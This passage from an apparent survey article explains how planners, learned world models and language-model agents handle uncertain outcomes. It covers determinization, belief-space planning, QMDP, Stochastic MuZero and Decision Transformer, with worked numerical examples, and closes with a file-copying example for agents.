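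The errors come from misestimating the cost of what lies beyond the edge of the search. Suppose the sidewalk robot has one stretch left, and the way from the street to the goal takes 50 steps that cost 1 each. If the planner assumes zero cost beyond the edge, it has to look 14 steps ahead before low speed appears better. With 13 steps, the street appears to cost only 12, just below the 12.5 at which the best speed changes. With a better estimate at the edge, a shorter search would be enough. SSiPP also stores what it learns from each search, so its estimates improve over repeated trials.

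### Every outcome, with unlimited retries

A planner can also be required to produce a policy that specifies an action for every state it may lead to. If the policy is *strong cyclic*, the agent can still reach a goal from each of these states by following it, though the policy may contain loops. Nebel and Mattmüller (2014), in *AI Planning*, give the example of building a house of cards that may collapse at every step. No policy can guarantee success within a fixed number of steps, but starting over after each collapse will eventually work if the fairness assumption holds, meaning that an action that can succeed does so sooner or later.

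A strong cyclic policy may take a very long time to reach its goal. If each step in building a house has a 50% chance of bringing the whole house down, a ten-step house takes 2,046 steps on average to finish. A twenty-step house takes about 2.1 million, or 24 days at one step per second. The policies for both houses are strong cyclic, and a planner that ignores probabilities cannot tell them apart.

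Many planners build these policies with a classical planner, much as RFF does. They find a plan in the all-outcomes determinization, look for outcomes it doesn't cover, and plan again from those outcomes until no uncovered outcomes remain. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) points out that uncertainty affects only which plans are still missing, not how the planner computes each one. Without dead ends, the number of calls to the classical planner is at most the number of states the policy can reach.

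The planner PRP, from *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (2012), needs fewer rules because it stores only the part of a state that matters for the next steps. A robot in the street needs to know where it is, but not which lights are on in nearby buildings. If twenty yes-or-no variables are irrelevant, one rule covers 2^20 (1,048,576) states.

To handle dead ends, a planner must take back earlier choices, which RFF does not do. When PRP's successor PR2 finds that a state has no solution, it forbids the actions that may lead there and searches again. In the climber's case, it might first plan to climb down alone, then discover the fatal fall, forbid climbing down and choose to call for help. Muise and colleagues show that PR2 eventually finds a strong cyclic policy if one exists. The search can also use single-outcome determinizations if the planner switches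 between them. For example, a model in which the climber always falls leads the planner directly to calling for help.

Requiring a path to the goal from every state can be too strict. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the robot, no strong cyclic policy exists, although almost any sensible plan would succeed. RFF would accept such a plan because the risk is below its threshold.

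The fairness assumption can also be wrong when the policy covers every outcome. For the jammed door in the earlier example, a model can list both outcomes of a push, "opens" and "stays shut", and pushing until the door opens is then a strong cyclic policy. But if the door never opens, the robot will push forever.

### Replanning with a guarantee

Schmalz (2021) proposed the replanner CoGNeRe in *Replanning with Guarantees for Planning under Uncertainty* to provide the guarantees that other replanners lack. CoGNeRe also collects plans from the all-outcomes determinization, but it then combines them using the real probabilities. The paper presents it as an algorithm that reaches an optimal policy in finite time.

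CoGNeRe represents a policy as a mixture of deterministic plans, plus loops where the agent can return to an earlier state. Each plan has a flow, which in a problem without loops is the probability that events follow that plan. A linear program minimizes the total of flow times cost. The plans' flows must add up to 1 and must divide at each action according to the real probabilities of its outcomes.

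For the sidewalk robot, with one stretch left and a cost of 50 from the street, there are four plans:

| Plan | Cost | Flow at high speed | Flow at low speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast and stay | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go fast, slide and get back | 51 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Go slowly and stay | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Go slowly, slide and get back | 52 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Expected cost | | 6 | 3 |

Without the constraint on probabilities, all the flow would go through the first plan at a cost of 1, which is the mistake in all-outcomes determinization. The constraint lets the planner use that plan only if it also sends a tenth of the flow through the slide, so low speed has the lowest cost.

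Realistic problems have far too many plans to list. CoGNeRe therefore uses *column generation*, a technique from operations research that starts with a few plans and adds others only if they would help. After solving the small linear program, it adjusts the cost of each action and looks for a plan or loop with a negative total cost, which is a deterministic planning problem. If one exists, CoGNeRe adds it and solves the program again. Otherwise, the current policy is optimal.

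The search also shows how much room for improvement remains. In problems without loops, the optimal cost V\* satisfies

$$z + c \le V^* \le z,$$

where z is the cost of the current policy and c is the adjusted cost of the best missing plan. If z is 6 and c is −4, the optimum is between 2 and 6. A user could stop when the gap is small enough, which limits the excess cost directly, whereas RFF limits only the chance of having to replan. CoGNeRe could also stop once the probability of reaching the goal exceeds a chosen level, such as 0.9.

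In preliminary tests, Schmalz found that CoGNeRe usually took longer than RFF to produce a useful policy but soon produced better ones. The main difficulty is that adjusted costs can be negative, so going around a loop may appear to reduce the total forever. Fast search methods handle such loops poorly, and Schmalz focused on problems where the agent never returns to an earlier state, such as problems with a fixed number of time steps or a limited supply of fuel. This excludes simple retries, unless the state also records the time or fuel left.

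Schmalz and Trevizan later used a closely related technique in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. Their planner, CG-iLAO\*, keeps every outcome but leaves out actions until it has evidence that they might improve the policy. If it first considered only high speed for the sidewalk robot, it would estimate a cost of 6, then find that low speed costs 3 and add it. Leaving out an action can make the planner overestimate the cost of a problem, but the remaining actions keep all their dangerous outcomes. CG-iLAO\* ignored up to 57% of the actions that the standard algorithm iLAO\* considers, and solved problems up to three times as fast.

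## What does a robot miss by planning on the most likely observation?

Most of the planners described so far are for problems in which the agent's state is known after every action. A robot with imperfect sensors has only a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the states it may be in. Suppose it believes with probability 0.7 that a cup is in the cupboard. If it looks inside and its camera is reliable, that probability changes to 1 or 0. Looking is thus an action with two possible outcomes, each a different belief state.

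A planner can therefore search over beliefs as it would over states. The goal can also be a belief. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez give their robot goals such as being more than 95% sure that the cup is in the cupboard, so a robot that is only 70% sure has a reason to look. Searching over beliefs is difficult because there are so many possible outcomes. A distance sensor can return any number within its range, and each number leads to a different belief.

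### Keeping one reading

In *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (2010), Platt, Tedrake and colleagues plan as if every future observation will be the most likely one. Each action then leads to a single new belief, so ordinary planning methods apply. *iX-BSP* (2021) describes this assumption as very common in belief-space planning and says it greatly reduces computation but worsens performance.

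The method represents the belief as a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a mean m, which is the robot's best estimate, and a variance σ². If a sensor measures the position directly with noise of variance w, a reading z changes the belief to

$$m' = m + K(z - m), \qquad \sigma'^2 = (1-K)\,\sigma^2, \qquad \text{where } K = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + w}.$$

With a prior variance of 4 and a sensor noise variance of 1, the Kalman gain K is 0.8 and the new variance is 0.8. Neither value depends on the reading, so the planner can work out in advance how much more certain the robot will be.

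The robot cannot work out its new estimate in advance. The most likely reading is m, so the robot plans as if its estimate will not change. But the difference between the actual reading and m has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so the change in the estimate has a variance of 0.8² × 5 = 3.2. The estimate moves by more than 1 unit about 58% of the time. The plan accounts for the robot becoming more certain after the reading, but not for the chance that the reading will show the old estimate was wrong.

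Leaving out that news does no harm if it makes every plan worse by the same amount. Platt and colleagues prove that their controller is optimal when the motion and the sensor are linear, which is a case of certainty equivalence. The robot's movements then have no effect on how much it learns, so it doesn't have to decide where to look.

In other cases, the omission changes the decision. Suppose the robot can take the reading before it sets out or after it arrives. Correcting its course costs 1 per squared unit at the start and 5 at the end, and the early reading adds a detour costing 2. Since the expected squared correction is 3.2, the true expected costs are 2 + 3.2 = 5.2 for the early reading and 5 × 3.2 = 16 for the late one. The planner's model includes no correction, so it compares 2 with 0 and chooses the late reading.

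### Following the plan and replacing it

Platt and colleagues find a path through belief space by dividing the path into segments and optimizing them together, requiring each segment to start where the previous one ends. The objective penalizes any variance left at the end. A feedback controller corrects small departures from the path. If the estimate moves further than a set threshold from its planned value, the robot replans from its current belief.

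They demonstrated the method in simulation on a robot that sees better in the light. Its sensor noise has a variance of ½(5 − x)², where x is its horizontal position, so the noise disappears at x = 5. The goal is at x = 0. The robot's initial estimate of its position is x = 2, with a variance of 5. A single reading would reduce that variance to 2.4 at the start, to 3.6 at the goal and to 0.45 at x = 4. The plan therefore leads away from the goal, stays for a while at x = 5 and then returns. In the example run, the initial estimate was wrong by about two units. The robot corrected the error as it moved into the light and then drove almost straight to the goal.

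In another simulation, a robot arm with a laser on its hand had to find a puck. Each laser reading gives one number, but the puck's position has two coordinates. The planner produced a scanning motion that nobody had programmed, moving the hand up and down in front of the puck to reduce the uncertainty in different directions in turn. These demonstrations show that the method can plan to gather information, but they include no success rates and no comparison with a planner that considers every possible reading.

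Platt and colleagues also prove that the estimate reaches the goal after a finite number of new plans. In the example with a variance of 4, the variance falls by 3.2, which equals the variance of the change in the estimate. More generally, a reading that moves the estimate a long way removes a lot of uncertainty. After enough such readings, too little uncertainty remains for another one to trigger a new plan.

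The proof assumes that the robot's movements add no uncertainty, that a suitable plan always exists and that sensor readings have a maximum size, which they do not under Gaussian noise. It also requires some sensor noise everywhere, so it does not strictly cover the robot that stops at x = 5. Most importantly, it is about the robot's estimate of its position, which can reach the goal while the robot is somewhere else.

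### Why QMDP doesn't look

An older simplification, QMDP, keeps more of the probabilities but gives the robot no reason to gather information. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced it. For a belief b, it averages the cost of each action over the states the robot may be in:

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

As before, Q\*(s, a) is the true expected cost of an action in a known state. Using it here means assuming that the robot will know its state after one step, whichever action it takes.

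Suppose a robot faces two doors. One leads to the goal and the other to a stairwell, which is a dead end with a penalty of 100. The robot has no idea which is which. It also incurs a penalty of 1 for going through a door, 3 for reading a sign that identifies the doors, and 1 for waiting.

| First action | QMDP's estimate | Estimate from the most likely observation |
|---|---|---|
| Go through a door | 51 | 51 |
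| Read the sign | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 5 |

With QMDP, the robot waits, because QMDP assumes the robot will know the right door a moment later. The robot learns nothing by waiting, so it makes the same choice again and never moves. In a planner that uses the most likely observation, only the sign changes the belief, so waiting first would just add 1 to the cost of reading it. The planner assumes the sign will point to, say, the left door, and plans to read it and go left. If the sign points right, the robot replans at no extra cost.

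*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) points out that QMDP reduces uncertainty only incidentally. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) makes a similar criticism of hindsight optimization. Like the clairvoyance bias, QMDP's error is always optimistic. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) notes that QMDP's estimate is an upper bound on the true value, or a lower bound when the values are costs.

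QMDP remains in use because it is fast. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) uses it for real-time planning in self-driving cars. The planner samples scenarios, each fixing the current state and the outcomes of all future chance events. After the first action the scenarios no longer affect one another, so a processor can search them in parallel. QMDP's assumption is probably less harmful on the road than in front of the two doors, because ordinary driving reveals a lot about other drivers. But the planner still assigns no value to edging forward to see past a parked van.

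### Two places at once

A Gaussian has only one peak, which causes a different problem when the robot has two separate hypotheses. Suppose an object is equally likely to be at position 0 or 10. The mean is 5 and the variance is 25. A Gaussian with these values gives a 31% chance that the object is within 2 units of position 5, where it cannot be. The robot plans on a reading of 5, the nominal outcome, which practically never happens because the real reading will be close to 0 or 10.

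If the sensor reports the position directly, the next reading mostly corrects the mistake. With other sensors the error can grow. *Efficient planning in non-Gaussian belief spaces and its application to robot grasping* (Platt, Kaelbling and colleagues, 2011) tested the 2010 method on an arm that had to center its hand on a gap between two boxes, using a laser that measured the distance straight ahead. The laser gave much the same reading all along the boxes, so many positions fit the data. The Gaussian filter moved its estimate in the wrong direction. Its variance still shrank, so the filter assigned high confidence to the wrong position.

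Their new method tracks the belief with a filter that allows any number of peaks. To plan, it takes the most likely state as its hypothesis, samples a few other states, and looks for movements that would produce very different readings under the hypothesis than under the others. Each sampled state adds a penalty of e^(−Φ), where Φ is the squared difference between the series of readings expected under that state and under the hypothesis, scaled by the noise. For one reading with a noise variance of 1, ignoring a term for how quickly readings change with position, a difference of 1 gives a penalty of 0.61 and a difference of 3 gives 0.01.

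The plan still assumes that the hypothesis is true, but carrying it out also tests the hypothesis, because the readings will usually contradict a wrong one. If the robot's belief differs too much from the planned belief, the robot picks a new hypothesis and replans.

Platt and colleagues tried this on a real two-armed robot that had to locate a box next to another box. In one run, the robot assumed that the boxes were 10 centimeters apart and began to scan the gap, but the boxes were touching. The robot detected this, pushed one box aside to make a gap and scanned again. In 12 trials with the boxes placed at random and 12 with the boxes touching, the final error was always below 2 centimeters. The trials with touching boxes generally took between 100 and 200 belief updates, compared with fewer than 100 for the others.

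The paper acknowledges that the method ignores the need for caution while the robot gathers information. A push that is harmless if the hypothesis is true might knock something off the table if another hypothesis is true, and the plan doesn't account for that difference.

### Searching without expecting to find

Planning on the most likely observation also works poorly when a robot is looking for something. Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, point out that the most likely observation is usually "nothing here", so the plan never includes seeing the object. The robot can then become certain of the object's location only by ruling out the alternatives, and the planner therefore produces a tour of every possible location.

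The robot can stop its tour when it finds the object, so the tour need not waste time, but overestimating its cost can lead to a worse plan. Suppose a cup is in one of six rooms with equal probability, and checking a room costs 1. The robot needs 3.3 checks on average to know where the cup is, but the plan's cost is 5 because it includes checking five empty rooms. If fetching another cup costs 4, the planner chooses that option, although searching would cost less on average.

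Christoffersen and colleagues instead predict the observation from the most likely state. Their planner picks the most likely room, assumes the object is there and plans to find it. In the example, this reduces the estimated cost of the search from 5 to 1, which is now too low. If another cup cost only 2, the robot would search when it should not. The plans are shorter, but the robot has to replan more often.

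They prove that if the object does not move and the sensor makes no errors, the robot needs at most about 1/δ + 1 plans, provided each plan checks places that the robot has not yet ruled out and that held at least a share δ of the original probability. Their planner uses a δ of 1/6, so it needs at most seven plans. The proof fails if searching one place can make another unreachable, for example because a door locks behind the robot. The robot must then replan from a dead end.

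The test was a simulated scavenger hunt in buildings with three to six rooms. The agent has to find a hint and then go to the marker the hint describes. It fails if it touches a wall, guesses too early or picks the wrong marker. A neural network trained to imitate the planner succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, compared with at most 5% for networks trained by reinforcement learning. One of the reinforcement learning networks found the hint almost every time but never learned to use it.

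This result is good evidence for imitating a planner, but it does not measure what the planner loses by expecting a single observation. The guess is the one irreversible choice in the task, and the planner's rules allow it only after the robot has seen the hint. A wrong assumption about the hint's location therefore only delays the robot.

### Household robots that replan

In *task and motion planning*, a robot must choose a sequence of steps, such as opening a kitchen drawer and picking up a block, and calculate how to move its arm. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez build directly on the 2010 work of Platt and colleagues. They handle uncertainty about the present by planning over beliefs, and uncertainty about the future by assuming one outcome and replanning if it does not occur. In *Modular Task and Motion Planning in Belief Space* (2015), Hadfield-Menell, Groshev and colleagues assume the robot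 will receive the most likely observation, which turns the problem into one that an off-the-shelf classical planner can solve.

*Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* warns that planning on the most likely observation fails when success depends on a different one. Its planner can choose which observation to expect, but it assigns a higher cost to unlikely ones, using the recovery-cost formula given earlier. Suppose looking for a block costs 1 and recovering from a failed look costs 3. If the chance of seeing the block is 0.5, the look costs 1 + 3 = 4 in the plan. If a cereal box blocks most of the view and the chance is only 0.1, the look costs 1 + 27 = 28. The robot will then move the box first if that costs less than 24, the difference between the two.

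Replanning after each action can also cause the loops described earlier. The robot may keep driving from one good grasping position to another. The paper's planner prevents this by first requiring each new plan to keep the remaining steps of the old one. It also postpones calculating arm movements until the robot needs them. With both changes, success rose from 52% to 80% in a task with a block in an unexpected drawer, and from 20% to 100% in one where the robot had to find and cook a block hidden behind boxes. Each figure comes from 25 simulated problems with a 10-minute planning limit. In these tasks, the robot can close a drawer again if it turns out to be empty.

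### Putting the other outcomes back

*Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* compares this kind of planning with its own planner, TAMPURA, which considers several outcomes. TAMPURA uses optimistic deterministic plans only to choose which actions to simulate. It counts how often each result occurs in the simulations and builds a small probabilistic model from the counts. The search algorithm LAO\* then solves that model, taking all its outcomes into account.

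The table shows the average score over 20 simulated runs. Higher is better, and each extra step reduces the score by 2%. All three planners learned their models in the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of ignoring outcomes when choosing actions. The last column shows all-outcomes determinization with a penalty for unlikely outcomes.

| Task | All learned outcomes | Most likely observation | Penalized all-outcomes |
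|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks at uncertain positions | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Sort objects of uncertain type | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Find and pick up a hidden object | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Slide a puck with unknown friction | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Carry blocks with uncertain location | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

In block stacking, the robot can recover from most failures, and ignoring outcomes made no clear difference. In the search for a hidden object, dropping anything counts as a failure, and the full planner, which kept the outcomes that the two determinized planners ignored, scored about twice as high as they did. With 20 runs per entry, chance could explain the difference between the two determinized planners on most tasks, but not the full planner's lead over them in the search task.

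The better plans did not take much longer to compute. In the search task, TAMPURA averaged 57 seconds per step, compared with 49 for planning on the most likely observation and 87 for the penalized version. This was possible because the learned model contains only a few actions for each belief.

On a real robot arm, TAMPURA searched for a cube by moving large objects before small ones, since a large object is more likely to hide the cube. In another task, it waited for a person's hand to leave the table before reaching across. The paper reports these as examples and gives no success rates for the real robot.

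Like hindsight optimization, TAMPURA can miss a rare outcome, because its learned model assigns zero probability to any result that never occurs in the simulations. If the robot drops a glass in 1% of attempts to grasp it, there is a 61% chance that 50 simulated grasps include no drops, in which case LAO\* will treat the grasp as safe.

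## Do agents with learned world models plan for one outcome?

The planners described so far use a model that lists the outcomes of each action. Many newer agents instead use a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings of past events to predict what will happen next. Nobody gives the network a list of outcomes or chooses a determinization, but it may still learn to predict a single outcome because of how its training measures error.

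### Predicting the average

Suppose a ball rolls toward a robot and at the last moment veers one meter to the left or right with equal probability. Write −1 for left and 1 for right. If a network makes one prediction ŷ and its training minimizes the squared error, the expected error is

$$\tfrac12(\hat y+1)^2+\tfrac12(\hat y-1)^2=\hat y^2+1.$$

The expected error is smallest at ŷ = 0, where it is 1, compared with 2 for predicting left or right. The network therefore learns to predict that the ball will go straight, which never happens. More data would only bring the prediction closer to 0.

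The robot is safe if it stands still, because the ball always misses the middle. But a planner that uses the network's output predicts a collision there. It may move the robot a meter to the left, where the ball hits it half the time.

In *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling*, Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) prove in general that training with squared error leads a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. They describe several well-known world models, including DINO-WM, TD-MPC2 and V-JEPA 2, as largely deterministic.

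Averaging differs from the determinizations described earlier because this network has replaced two real outcomes with an impossible one, whereas a reduced model never adds outcomes. A network trained on absolute error would instead predict the median. If the ball went right 90% of the time, that network would predict right, as in most-likely-outcome determinization.

### One model, two planners

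*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) tested how much averaging predicted paths affects planning. A simulated robot had to get past an obstacle, and the same action could take it along either of two routes. Huang trained a network to predict a mixture of bell curves, so that each route could have its own curve and probability. One planner scored each action on the average predicted path. Another used the same network but scored many sampled paths and averaged the scores. The table also shows planners with other kinds of model.

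| What the planner used | Collisions | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Average path from the mixture | 55.6% | 1.20 |
| Sampled paths from the mixture | 0.25% | 1.16 |
| Sampled paths from one wide bell curve | 0% | 1.45 |
| A few exact paths with probabilities | 6.0% | 1.16 |
| The simulator's true probabilities | 0.18% | 1.16 |

The average path could miss the obstacle even when one of the two real routes hit it. The single bell curve covered both routes and the space between them, so the planner using it took a long detour. Huang designed the task to have two distinct routes, so the result shows how large the error can be but not how common it is. In a separate prediction test, a single bell curve did about as well as the mixture when the two outcomes nearly overlapped.

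The planner that sampled from the mixture had to evaluate each action across all the samples, so it could not choose a different action for each future. This avoided the clairvoyance bias of hindsight optimization.

Sampling each moment separately can also produce paths that switch between outcomes. In another test, an object could turn up, turn down or go straight. A model that drew a new direction for every frame gave each direction about the right probability, but 99.6% of its sampled paths switched direction partway. Drawing one direction for the whole path eliminated the switching.

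### MuZero and games of chance

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go by searching with a learned model. The model predicts quantities used in the search, such as the value of a position and the likely next moves, rather than an image of the board, so it need not produce a blurred average of several possible boards. But in the model, each action still leads to exactly one internal state.

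This is a disadvantage in 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles and a new tile appears at random after each slide. Suppose the new tile lands on the left or right with equal probability, and the winning reply is to slide up in one case and down in the other. A player who sees the tile always wins. A search with only one state after the slide must choose the same reply for both cases, so the value it gives the position is at most 0.5 instead of 1.

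Hindsight optimization has the opposite flaw, because it lets the planner know about the tile too early. MuZero searches again after every real move, so it can respond to tiles that have already appeared. The single state mainly causes errors when the value of a move depends on the player's ability to respond later.

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero to remove this limit. Stochastic MuZero divides each step in two, as Schrittwieser (2022) explains in a blog post with the same title. An action first leads to an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon board after one player has moved but before the other rolls the dice. A chance outcome then leads to the next state.

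The model learns the possible chance outcomes during training. A second network assigns what happened next to one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns how likely each code is after each afterstate. During the search, the planner chooses the actions but samples the codes according to their probabilities, whereas under all-outcomes determinization it could also choose the chance outcome, such as a lucky roll.

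Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero at 2048. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports an average score of about 510,000 for Stochastic MuZero. The best earlier programs relied on a simulator of the game, whereas Stochastic MuZero learned its own model.

Stochastic MuZero used a much smaller search than the backgammon program GNUbg and still beat its Grandmaster setting, which examines several million positions per move. In backgammon, the model learned 21 chance outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, where nothing is random, it learned only one.

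These games show that a network can learn the possible outcomes without being given them. But even the rarest backgammon rolls, the doubles, each have a 1 in 36 chance, so every outcome came up many times in training. The games do not test whether the network would learn an outcome that occurs once in a million steps.

### Asking for a lucky result

Some agents learn from recordings without building an explicit world model. Decision Transformer, for example, learns to predict which action the recorded agent took, given the state and the total reward that followed. When a user specifies a high total reward, the network produces the actions that usually came before such a reward.

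Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this fails when a high reward may have been due to luck. The network learns to choose action a in state s with probability

$$\Pr(a\mid s,R)\;\propto\;\pi_D(a\mid s)\,\Pr(R\mid s,a),$$

where R is the requested reward and π_D is how often the recorded agent took the action.

In their gambling example, the recorded agent chose equally often among three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. Among the recordings with a reward of 1, two thirds therefore come from the safe action and one third from the first gamble. An agent that imitates them receives an average of

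$$\tfrac23\times 1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17,$$

although it could have had 1 every time. More data does not help, because the losing gambles are never among the recordings that the agent imitates.

The sidewalk robot could make the same mistake. Suppose one stretch remains, the cost from the street is 50, and the robot drove fast in half the recordings and slowly in the other half. The lowest recorded cost is 1, which the robot achieved only when it drove fast and did not slide. If a user asks for a cost of 1, the robot drives fast, at a true expected cost of 6. All-outcomes determinization leads to the same choice. If the user asks for a cost of 2, the robot drives slowly, at an expected cost of 3, but the user would have to know that 2 is the better request.

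The formula only partly resembles all-outcomes determinization, because it still takes account of probability. In the gambling example, the safe action is twice as likely as the gamble because it yields 1 twice as often. Probability stops mattering when only a lucky action can produce the requested reward, as with the robot's cost of 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, an agent of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if selecting the recordings that achieved it does not change the odds of the chance events in them. Their remedy, ESPER, uses one network to sort the recordings into groups and another to predict the next state. Training encourages groups that reveal which actions the agent took but do not help predict the outcomes of chance events. ESPER then replaces each recording's reward with the average for its group. In the sidewalk example, the fast runs would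 all have a cost of 6 and the slow runs a cost of 3, so asking for the lowest cost would lead to low speed.

The table shows the average reward, where 1 is the maximum. The 2048 task was a simplified version that ended in success when the player made a 128 tile. CQL is a standard method that estimates the average value of each action.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
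| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simplified 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer did no better in the game 2048 when trained on all 5 million steps of data than when trained on 5% of them. In Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes made random mistakes, ESPER scored 0.99. The paper reports Decision Transformer's score there as 0.8 in a table but at most 0.2 in the text.

CQL's perfect score in the gambling task shows that the problem comes from selecting by reward, not from learning from recordings. ESPER, however, needs a fairly accurate model of what happens next, and its results can vary with the training settings and with how it happens to group the recordings.

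### Do current world models give outcomes the right probabilities?

Many newer world models generate a different future each time they run. Porcher and colleagues tested theirs, FlowWM, on two shapes that move around a box. At each wall, a shape either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability. The researchers could list every possible future, so they measured how far each one was from the nearest prediction. The average error was 18.8 for a deterministic model of the same design, 4.3 for FlowWM, and 1.0 for the true futures measured in the same way. Both results of a collision were common, so the test is weak evidence about rare ones. How best to plan with the sampled futures is still an open question.

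On driving videos, FlowWM's detection score counts only the best of several predictions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that such scoring hides errors in the probabilities a model assigns to outcomes. If the recorded video shows a crash and one of the model's three samples does too, the model gets full credit, whether the real risk was one in three or one in a thousand.

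Two benchmarks from August 2026 measure the probabilities more directly. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven video models 50 times on each of 50 scenes. Half the scenes, such as a coin toss, had outcomes with known probabilities, while for the other half only the possible outcomes were known. On the second half, the models produced between 42% and 72% of the possible outcomes on average. These averages exclude scenes in which too few of the videos had a readable result.

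On the scenes with known probabilities, the best model's average error was 20.5, roughly the error of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time instead of 50%. Part of this is sampling noise, since with 50 runs even a perfect model would have an average error of about 6 on a coin and 13 on a die. But Pu and colleagues found that more runs left the errors largely unchanged, and that adding irrelevant text to a scene could change how often each outcome occurred.

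*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models on nine scenes, with 32 videos of each. The models tended to produce a few outcomes too often. In the most extreme case, the die landed on the same number in every Veo 3.1 video. Such a model is close to a determinization, although it generates its videos at random.

Neither benchmark provides much evidence about very rare outcomes. In *CaliBench*'s roulette scene, the ball should land on green with a probability of 1/37, so even a perfect model would have a 42% chance of producing no green in 32 videos. In another scene, a ball drops through rows of pegs and should land in each of the two outermost slots with a probability of 1/1,024. A perfect model would miss a given outermost slot in 97% of 32-video tests. A robot may have to account for accidents that are far rarer.

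A model may also favor common behavior even when it has evidence of something rarer. Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, test this with colliding objects that look the same but bounce differently. The model is given a video of one collision and must predict another. Their method compares how well each known bouncing rule fits the video, then adds an adjustable preference τ for rules that were common in training. If one rule was 16 times as common as another, the rarer rule must fit better by more than τ ln 16, or about 2.8τ. Setting τ to zero removes the preference, but the video must still contain enough evidence to identify the rare rule.

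### Outcomes that are written down nowhere

A user can still find the outcomes that a determinized planner ignores, because the full model lists them. A learned model usually has no such list. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that each history appears in training once, with one recorded future. If the sidewalk robot never slid in the recordings, nothing in the data shows that it could.

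A large dataset doesn't necessarily solve this. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a dataset may show a scene many times but contain few outcomes of a particular action there. For example, a thousand recordings of slow driving provide little information about the risk of driving fast.

Replanning with a learned model may also work less well after a surprise. When the robot slides, FF-Replan still has a description of the street and its exits. A learned model's training data may include few recordings that start in the street, so the model is likely to be least accurate just when the robot needs a new plan. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) found that false predictions concentrate where training data is sparse, and that signals available while the model runs can predict these errors. A robot could use such signals to slow down before it enters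 a situation its model doesn't cover. The paper also found that collecting data in the right places reduces the errors, and that as few as 50 new recordings were enough to adapt a model to an unfamiliar environment.

Testing a model on random examples can miss the gap. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studies game models written as computer code. If a rule applies in a fraction r of random test games, the chance that N games all miss it is

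$$(1-r)^N.$$

A rule that applies in one game in a thousand has a 37% chance of never coming up in a thousand tests. But a rule that is rare in random play may matter in every planned game. For example, if the model omits a penalty for entering one corner of the board, and entering it otherwise looks like a good move, the planner will go there every time. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) extends the argument to continuous movement, where a model can pass its tests and be exact everywhere except one region, yet still lead the planner into that region.

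## Do language-model agents plan for one expected result?

A language model can often identify what might go wrong with an action even if nobody has listed the action's possible outcomes. In a *language-model agent*, the model chooses actions, such as running a command or clicking a link, and reads the results. Whether the failures it can identify affect its choices depends partly on how the agent works.

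Some agents write a full list of steps at the start. Others choose one action, read the result and then choose the next, as in the widely used ReAct method. In a third design, a language model predicts the results of several candidate actions before the agent picks one.

A fixed list of steps resembles a plan made with most-likely-outcome determinization because it has no branches and works only if every step has a suitable result. An agent that revises after each result resembles FF-Replan, except that a language model can read the error message and try something else, while FF-Replan always plans with the same model. An agent that simulates its actions considers only the results it predicts, which may be just one per action.

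These are analogies, since nobody has deleted outcomes from a language model. One way to test them is to keep the expected result the same and make a bad result more likely or more severe. An agent that plans only on the expected result will not change its choice.

### Moving files to a new disk

Suppose an agent has to copy a folder to a new disk and then delete the originals. Copying fails once in 50 attempts. In half of these failures the copy command returns an error, and in the other half it stops early but reports success. The penalty is 1 for each step and 1,000 for losing files, and a second attempt always works.

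| Agent | After an error (1%) | After a silent failure (1%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed list | Deletes the originals | Deletes the originals | 22 |
| Revises after each result | Copies again | Deletes the originals | 12.01 |
| Revises, and compares the folders before deleting | Copies again | Copies again | 3.03 |

The table assumes that the fixed list runs to the end even after an error. A script that stops at the first error would avoid half the losses.

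Revising the plan doesn't help with the silent failure, because the agent gets the same message as after a complete copy. To detect the failure, the agent has to compare the two folders. An agent that expects copying to work has no reason to do this, because it expects the comparison to raise the plan's cost from 2 to 3 without changing the result.

An agent that simulates results before deleting anything could predict the loss, but it might not. The chance that files are missing after a success message is about 1%, so if the agent samples three possible results with the right probabilities, there is a 97% chance that none includes missing files.

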